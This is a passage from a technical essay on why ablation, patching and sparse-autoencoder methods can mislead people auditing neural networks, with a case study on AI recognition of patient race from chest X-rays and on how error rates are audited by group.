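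But the autoencoder is trained to keep the penalty low, so its latents may not match the features that the network uses. Suppose A and B often occur together. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. Describing it as A plus B takes two latents at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth latent, it can reduce the penalty to λ by learning one for "A and B together". The latent for A would then be zero on an input with both features. An auditor who removed the latent for A would see no change on that input, even if the network depended on A.

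The reconstruction is also imperfect. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared one layer's natural activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them, and found that the two sets differed more than natural activations differ from one another. An auditor should therefore compare the output after removing a latent with the output from the unedited reconstruction, just as an edited face should be compared with a reconstructed one.

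Mueller adds that sparse autoencoders take a lot of computing power to train, and that one trained on a model may not suit the same model after further training or editing. This matters for audits because companies often adapt a model before using it. Even a suitable autoencoder may not help. In the AuditBench experiments, it helped the auditing agent with one hidden behaviour but not with another.

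### Values the network never produces

An auditor can set a neuron to a value that it never takes on real inputs. The network then has to process an off-distribution representation, much as an image classifier has to process a photograph with a grey square in it.

Yavuz shows that setting neurons to zero can be misleading. He gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held for new wordings and new questions. An auditor might well conclude from these results that the neurons store facts about capitals.

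Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the values they took on other capital questions, and the answers barely changed. These values were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a size of about 2.5. The model depended on that steady signal, but he found no evidence that it contained information about a particular city.

The average can be just as unnatural. Mueller repeats an example in which two neurons' activations always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which the activations never reach. Patching in a real value from another input doesn't avoid the problem if the auditor patches only one of the two neurons. Grant and colleagues consider activations that fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin. Suppose one input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second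 neuron's value from the second input gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre. They prove that patching enough pairs of inputs will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

Moving activations outside their natural range is sometimes harmless. If later layers use only the sum of two activations, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 doesn't affect those layers, even if the pair falls outside the natural range. Grant and colleagues worry about changes that activate a pathway the network doesn't use on real inputs. The output may then match the auditor's prediction for the wrong reason.

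Makelov, Lange and Nanda constructed a case like this in 2023. A small version has three activations. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output, but is 0 on every real input. The third is also 1 or −1, and is the one that the model uses. The model outputs "are" if

2 × second + third

is positive, and "is" if it is negative. Researchers often patch a direction, meaning a fixed combination of activations, because features may be spread over several neurons. Suppose they patch the direction that weights the first two activations equally, copying its value from "The managers" into "The manager".

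| | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1, "is" |
| "The managers" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, "are" |
| "The manager", patched | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1, "are" |

The patch combines an activation that later layers ignore with one that never varies, and it doesn't change the activation the model uses to keep track of plurals. Patching either of the first two separately would have no effect, but the combined patch works perfectly, which makes it seem to have found where the model keeps track of plurals.

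Researchers have disagreed about how often this happens in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to study it. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, so they didn't affect the models' normal answers. When a patch succeeded, the researchers switched the pathways off and repeated the patch to check whether it had relied on them.

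One common method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction until patching it produces the expected answer. When Liu and Chen ran it on a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, if those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 small and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

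Checking how far the patched activation is from natural ones did not work as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Forcing neurons in the later layers back into their normal ranges and measuring how much of the answer disappeared worked better. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the search still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases.

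These results show what can happen when a hidden pathway exists. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard methods relied on neurons outside their normal range, and patching a whole activation never did. Patching a whole activation therefore seems much safer than using a search trained to find a direction. But the check for out-of-range neurons caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which single neurons behaved abnormally.

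### When another component takes over

Removing one part of a network can also have little effect because another part takes over its role. A well-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that do little unless the main three are removed.

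*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model scores "Mary" 2.57 points higher than "John". Removing all three main heads changes this gap by only 0.28 points, or about 11%. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

This is preemption, as with Suzy and Billy, except that researchers can observe the intermediate steps inside the network. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described similar behaviour, in which later layers compensate for a missing one, and called it the Hydra effect. The general term for this kind of compensation is self-repair.

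An auditor who removes one head at a time may underestimate the main heads and miss the backups altogether. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant head using only measurements of each head in the intact model. Their own method starts with a group S of main heads that the researcher already knows, and calculates for every other head u

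growth = (effect of removing u once S is gone) − (effect of removing u while S is present)

If removing a head changes the output by 0.02 with the main heads present and by 0.50 without them, its effect grows by 0.48, which suggests that it is a backup. The growth is about zero for an irrelevant head, which has little effect either way, and for a head that matters equally in both conditions. Heads that were important all along therefore don't fill the list of likely backups.

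On GPT-2 small, this ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. So the backups are specific to these heads rather than a general reaction to damage. The method requires knowing the main heads, so an auditor starting from nothing would have to find them first.

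Redundancy of this sort is probably common. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing two units together did more harm than the combined harm of removing each alone. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls redundancy ubiquitous in networks and links it to dropout, a training method that switches off random units so the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

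Redundancy may also grow with size and training. In *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), removing one or two heads destroyed the ability to copy text in small models and early in training, but in larger, fully trained models it took removing three. Not every behaviour has a neat backup, though. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuit that distinguished living from non-living things in four models, then searched for a second one and found almost nothing. The result applies only to their search method, so a more diffuse backup could still exist.

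When a feature is spread over many neurons, removing its direction from all of them at once can work better than removing a single neuron. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), which studies an unusual type of network, removing a single unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words barely changed the predictions. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing directions instead of units. An auditor then has to find the right direction, and the search can lead to a hidden pathway instead.

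### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller argues that any method that changes one component at a time will systematically miss causes that have a substitute, whether the substitute is a backup or was active all along. He adds that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the missed causes would not be a random sample and the auditor's picture of the network would be biased. He sees this as a problem even for people who may accept missing a few causes because there are so many components to search.

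Mueller gives another reply to the earlier objection that continuous scores make the problem disappear. Effects can fade along a chain, so a neuron may have almost no effect on the output even though it strongly affects a second neuron that strongly affects the output.

This is his other main point: counterfactual dependence does not always carry along a chain. In the standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. She survived because she ducked, and ducked because of the boulder, but she didn't survive because of the boulder. In a network, suppose that

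B = A + 5 and C = min(1, B)

With A at 1, B is 6 and C is 1. Removing A changes B to 5, and setting B to 0 changes C to 0. So A affects B and B affects C, but removing A leaves C at 1.

Mueller cites conditions under which C must depend on A if B depends on A and C depends on B. For example, it is enough that A can bring about every possible value of B and that every path from A to C goes through B. He thinks single neurons will rarely meet these conditions, because many neurons influence B at once and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between A and C. The running list of numbers as a whole could serve as a B that every path goes through, but it is far too large for anyone to name.

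A researcher who keeps only components with a clear effect on the output can therefore miss the early steps of the explanation. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had used sparse autoencoders to find a latent for "the next item in a sequence", but the resulting diagram didn't show how the model calculated it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that latent instead of on the model's answer. He found latents for particular numbers, which fed into latents for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences. He also found some that responded to numbers in citations, which probably reflect the test texts more than how the model counts. Including every local link would soon make the diagram unreadable, so he recommends testing on more varied texts to filter out such details.

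For redundant causes, Mueller proposes testing in both directions, as described earlier. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to classify connections between components. They replace one connection's value in a normal run with its value from an altered sentence, and they also restore one connection's normal value in the altered run.

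| How two connections combine | Replace one in the normal run | Restore one in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Large effect |
| Sum | Some effect | Some effect |

Most methods for finding circuits only replace values, so they miss OR connections or find just one of each pair. If replacing the first connection's value changes nothing, the program discards that connection. The second then has no substitute, so the program keeps it. If the program had tested them in the other order, it would have kept the first.

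The researchers checked the connections they had classified as OR in GPT-2 small and found that removing one had little effect. These connections nearly always came from components that did the same job. Circuits found by using both tests were also more complete than circuits of the same size found by replacement alone, since removing them did more damage, but they reproduced the model's behaviour no better. The two tests can also both fail, as they would for the lender that refuses anyone with (a AND b) OR (c AND d).

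### Has anyone found two simultaneous causes?

Backup heads show that preemption occurs in language models. When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The OR connections in GPT-2 small may be an example in a smaller model, but they may also be backups, because removing one of a pair gives the same result whether the other was already producing the effect or only took over afterwards. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is also tiny by current standards.

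Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) go further in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, arguing that several mechanisms for the same task coexist in normal operation, which differs from having a backup that activates after damage. They searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could complete the "Mary and John" sentences with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and shared only 96. With either set alone, GPT-2 produced the right name every time.

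Another measurement makes this hard to interpret as overdetermination. Removing only the first set reduced accuracy to 46.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. About 93% of the second set's connections were still in place, so the model should have continued to answer correctly if that set had been sufficient in normal operation. The 96 connections shared by both sets may have been essential, or the other remaining connections may have interfered. The experiment does show that a circuit can perform a task perfectly in isolation without being the only one that can.

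Yavuz looked for alternatives on a smaller scale by testing every subset of a group of neurons. He used questions that need two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. This shifted the model's preference from the answer to the full question ("Scar") to the answer to the simpler one ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

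Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer contained between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from the scores and did not check the text the model would write. He found them more often when the model had been less sure of its original answer.

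So there is often more than one way to make a model give a different answer. Mueller was looking for two groups of neurons that were each enough to produce the original answer, which this doesn't show. Yavuz's measurements also support Mueller's suspicion that the effects of causes in a network mostly add together. Summing the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of the subsets fairly well, though it tended to overestimate them, and only about 1% of pairs clearly interacted. But Yavuz chose the 12 neurons in a way that favoured those that mattered individually, so he may have left out neurons that matter only in combination.

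## A hard case: race recognised from X-ray images

Most of the examples so far cast doubt on one or two of the four assumptions, but this one casts doubt on all four. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image networks to predict from chest X-rays alone whether patients had described themselves as Black, white or Asian. The networks were right far more often than expected.

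Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and that race plays no part in reading one. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares radiologists with a neural network on 480 chest X-rays. Three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience of chest imaging, judged the patients' race, sex and age, and a simple classifier did the same from the network's activations. The paper concludes that the network encoded this information beyond human levels.

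The usual measure in these studies is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient from the other group. Suppose three Black patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The Black patient scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.89 doesn't mean that the network classifies 89% of patients correctly, because that also depends on the cut-off score used to classify them.

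Gichoya and colleagues used three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford and a third from Emory University in Atlanta. Their main networks had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on, and still had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from the other two. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and, less well, from mammograms (0.81).

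Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a network that diagnoses pneumonia treats Black patients differently. The network's input has no race flag to switch, and the auditor can't get an X-ray of the same patient as a member of another race, so the auditor first has to find out what in the image shows race.

### Suspects with names

Gichoya and colleagues began with features that doctors already had names for. They trained simple predictors on patients' records, without the images.

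| Information given to the predictor | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |

The bottom row is the most informative because features that reveal little separately could reveal a lot together, though these didn't. Still, a record is much coarser than an image. It may list an enlarged heart, while the X-ray shows the heart's exact size and shape. A poor prediction of race from disease labels therefore doesn't rule out that the network uses visible traces of disease.

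Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the network still predicted race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95. But when the researchers trained a network on data in which the diseases were equally distributed between groups, the AUC for Black patients fell to 0.75. Balancing a data set usually means discarding images, so having less training data may explain some of the drop. It is still the largest drop found in testing any of the medical explanations, and it deserves more attention than the paper gives it.

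Bone density could also have revealed race, since Black patients have denser bones on average. To obscure bone, which appears bright in X-rays, the researchers capped every pixel at 60% of full brightness. Networks trained on the capped images still identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.945 in the two collections tested. The researchers acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

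These results cast doubt on the assumption that somebody can name the feature. They also show that a sensible list of candidate features may include little of what the network uses. The assumption that someone will think of the right test had already failed, because people who believed that X-rays don't show race had no reason to check a diagnostic network for it.

### Removing parts of the picture

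A chest X-ray can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that form the chest's outline to fine ones that form its texture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones. If race showed only in the texture, a low-pass filter would remove the signs of it.

Neither filter stopped the networks from predicting race until the images were badly degraded. Networks trained on high-pass images continued to predict race even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise the images as X-rays. The study's 2021 preprint, *Reading Race* by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, also divides most of the frequency range into six bands. Removing any one band left the AUC for white patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Keeping only one band gave 0.84 to 0.87 for five of the six, and 0.75 for the band with the finest detail.

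Race in X-rays challenges the assumption that an auditor can change one feature alone. A useful filter would remove race and leave the signs of disease. According to Banerjee and colleagues, only extreme damage to the image reduced race prediction much, and the damage was often well past the point where a radiologist could still make a diagnosis. Even X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels gave AUCs of 0.63 to 0.66 for predicting race.

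The researchers then divided each X-ray into a 3 by 3 grid. They blanked out one patch at a time, much as in patch occlusion, and trained a new network on the results. Whichever patch was missing, the AUC for white patients was 0.90 or 0.91, compared with about 0.94 for the same type of network on whole images. They also trained networks on a single patch, enlarged to full size:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
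|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues write that in most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole image. That is a fair description of the top row but overstates the results for the rest. Still, the patches are redundant, because no patch is necessary and several are nearly sufficient.

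A rough calculation indicates that the nine patches largely repeat the same information. If they carried independent clues to race, and the scores followed bell curves, combining them would give an AUC above 0.99, but the whole image gave 0.94 with this type of network and 0.98 with the best one. This redundancy undermines the assumption that changing a feature by itself will reveal its role, because, as in cases of overdetermination, removing one sufficient source leaves the others in place.

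### Retrained or only tested?

An experimenter who blanks out a patch can either train a new network on the altered images or test the old one on them. Training a new network doesn't show how much the old one relied on the patch. If the old network predicted race using only the top left patch, a new network trained with that patch blanked out would learn to use another patch and achieve nearly the same AUC.

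So retraining shows that the remaining pixels contain information about race, not that the original network used it. Banerjee and colleagues' description of the methods makes it possible to sort the experiments:

| Change to the X-rays | New network trained on them? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness capped at 60% | Yes | 0.945 and 0.96 |
| One patch of nine blanked | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one patch of nine kept | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
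| Shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Random noise added | No | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | No | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions marked by saliency maps covered | No | 0.67 or more |
| Only the lungs visible | No | 0.68–0.74 |
| Everything except the lungs visible | No | 0.85–0.87 |

Five radiologists examined the saliency maps, which are a kind of attribution map, and found no part of the anatomy that consistently mattered. Covering the marked regions lowered the AUC, but the network could still predict race from what was left.

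We learn more about the original network from the experiments without retraining, but they have the usual problem that the altered images are unlike the ones it was trained on. The blur results suggest that this matters. Networks trained on low-pass images, which are blurred, did well until the blur was severe, whereas the original network, which hadn't been trained on blurred images, lost much of its ability on them. The amounts of blur may have differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

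The figures for noise, blur and covered regions also need some caution. Those in the table come from the main text of the published paper, while the preprint's supplement gives 0.64 to 0.72 for noise, 0.59 to 0.64 for blur and 0.79 to 0.88 for covered regions. The network does better than guessing in both versions, as the paper concludes, but the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

### How the X-ray was taken

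Hospitals may use different X-ray machines, and the beam can pass through the patient from front to back, from back to front or from the side. If one group of patients gets a particular kind of X-ray more often, a network can learn to associate that kind of X-ray with the group.

Gichoya and colleagues thought this couldn't be the main explanation. Their models could still predict race when the images came from only one type of equipment or one hospital location, and they also worked on images from other hospitals. The researchers also note that all the patients in the Boston and Stanford collections were X-rayed in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

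That presumption now looks doubtful. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that the settings used to take and process X-rays affect race prediction, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes technical factors, such as the X-ray view, as major contributors. It also cites a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues in which a model could identify race from a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which contains no anatomy because it doesn't record where the pixels are.

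Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic network with several of the precautions that this research recommends. They used only frontal X-rays, one per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped them during training. They then froze the network and trained a small classifier to predict race from its activations. The AUC was 0.64 on Boston patients and 0.62 on Stanford patients. Banerjee and colleagues had got 0.80 to 0.86 from a diagnostic network in a similar experiment. The studies differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the effect of the precautions, but the gap suggests that a diagnostic network can carry much less information about race than the headline figures imply.

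They also tested whether removing the area around the lungs would help.

| Images used | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Diagnosis AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Everything except the lungs and a margin blanked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it reduced race prediction on the Stanford images slightly, by 0.03, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. It did not reduce race prediction on the Boston images. The gaps in diagnostic performance between racial groups shrank slightly at Stanford and grew slightly in Boston.

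Equipment and settings are therefore part of the explanation, perhaps a large part, but they don't easily explain why models could still predict race from images taken on a single type of machine. These results don't show how much anatomy, disease and equipment each contributed to the original AUC of 0.98. Because these sources carry so much of the same information, their measured shares would depend on the order in which researchers removed them.

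### Does a diagnostic network use what it knows?

These findings concern whether a network *can* predict race, but a hospital needs to know whether a network trained to find disease relies on race when it makes a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. They base that claim on disparities that other researchers had reported, and their own experiments don't test it.

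The frozen networks don't show whether disease networks use race either, because this kind of probing shows only that the information is present. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) investigated whether disease networks use it in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, race was about as easy to predict from the activations of single-disease networks as from those of a network trained only on everyday photographs, which had not been trained to detect race in X-rays. If training on disease had made the other networks rely on race, one would expect race to be easier to predict from their activations than from the photograph network's.

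Glocker and colleagues also found that disparities in diagnosis tended to disappear once they accounted for differences in age, sex and disease. This suggests that shortcuts based on race played a minor role at most. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), by the same group, reports larger differences between racial groups in a foundation model, a large network meant to be adapted to many tasks. A result for one diagnostic network may therefore not apply to another.

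*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* draws a stronger conclusion. It covers X-rays, eye images and skin images, and argues that encoding such attributes leads to gaps in fairness. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues proposed a way to test for this link. They measure how strongly various models encode an attribute and how unequally those models treat the groups, then calculate the correlation. If the models that encode the attribute more strongly also treat the groups more unequally, the models are probably using the attribute as a shortcut.

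Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to remove the information and see what happened. They used 230,697 X-rays from the Boston collection and six existing networks that had never been trained on it. For each network, they proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded the activations and trained a simple classifier to detect a condition, such as fluid in the lungs.
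2. They removed whatever part of each activation a straight-line formula could predict from the patient's race. If an activation averaged 2.0 for Black patients and 1.4 for white ones, this made the averages almost equal.
3. They trained a new classifier on the altered activations and recorded how far the AUC for the condition fell.

They repeated this for 24 patient characteristics and ten findings. The averages for three of the characteristics were:

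| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it | Fall in diagnostic AUC when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race, Black or white | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict than race but mattered about 12 times as much to diagnosis. This makes medical sense because heart failure causes changes such as fluid and an enlarged heart, which are among the findings the classifiers had to detect. Evidently, we can't reliably judge how much a diagnosis depends on a characteristic by how easily we can predict it from the network's activations.

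The result doesn't rule out that the networks use race. After the removal, a more flexible classifier could still predict race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more flexible diagnostic classifier might use it too. A harsher method of removal gave the same ranking of characteristics, though small effects remained for sex and race. The experiment also leaves the networks unchanged, whereas hospitals' systems are often trained further.

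Step 3 has the same weakness as the patch experiments, because the researchers trained a new classifier after removing the information. The new classifier may have found substitutes for race among the other activations. The small fall in performance therefore shows only that a classifier can do nearly as well without the simple race signal, not that the original classifier ignored it.

Removing race barely changed the differences between groups. For each condition, Kim and colleagues measured the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest diagnostic AUC. The gap averaged 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 afterwards. They think it mostly reflects differences between groups in how common each condition is and how it looks on X-rays. Some of it is also chance, because random variation alone would produce a gap between the highest and lowest of four groups, especially when some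 groups are small. Averaged over the conditions, the groups' AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.752 to 0.767.

### Counting errors by group

An auditor can still find out whether a network makes more mistakes for one group than another. This requires the network's predictions, the correct diagnoses and each patient's race. The auditor doesn't have to identify or change any feature, and the count of mistakes includes those caused by features that work only in combination. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits by race, sex and age, and ask that medical data sets record patients' self-reported race to make these audits possible.

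Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, concentrate on underdiagnosis, in which the network labels a sick patient healthy. They chose it because a patient whom the network wrongly clears may get no treatment. The rate for a group is

sick patients labelled healthy / all sick patients

According to Gichoya and colleagues' summary of the results, these networks would wrongly label more Black and female patients as healthy than white and male patients.

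A difference in error rates is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the network responded to race. Suppose a network misses 30% of mild cases and 10% of severe ones, whatever the patient's race. If 80% of the sick patients in group A have mild disease, the network misses 26% of them. If only 30% of the sick patients in group B have mild disease, it misses 16%. The 10-point gap comes entirely from the difference in severity. Comparing patients with equally severe disease would remove the gap, but, as with Leavitt's effects of race, someone has to decide which differences to hold equal. Even if the network ignores race, it still serves patients in group A worse.

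Equal error rates don't rule out an effect of race on the network's diagnoses either. Race could cause the network to miss disease in some Black patients and detect it in others, and the two effects could cancel out. The results also depend on the cut-off for calling a patient sick. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, AUC differed between racial groups by around 0.07, but at one common choice of cut-off the false-alarm rates differed by 0.14 or more. The auditor also needs correct diagnoses for comparison. In the Boston data, a program extracts the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so a mistake the radiologists made more often for one group could count as a correct answer.

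Even perfectly measured error rates can't explain what happened to one patient. Suppose an auditor matches Black and white patients on everything relevant and finds that the network misses pneumonia in 26 of every 100 Black patients and 16 of every 100 white patients. These rates don't show whether the network would have found pneumonia in a particular one of the 26 if she had been white.

If the matching is good, the network would have missed only 16 of the 100 Black patients had they been white. It would therefore have found the disease in at least 10 of the 26 it missed. But it might have found the disease in all 26 and missed 16 of the other patients instead. The chance that race made the difference for her is therefore between 38% and 100%, and testing more patients would not narrow that range. To narrow it, the auditor would need to know how the network would respond to the X-ray she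 would have had if she were white, and nobody knows how to make that image.
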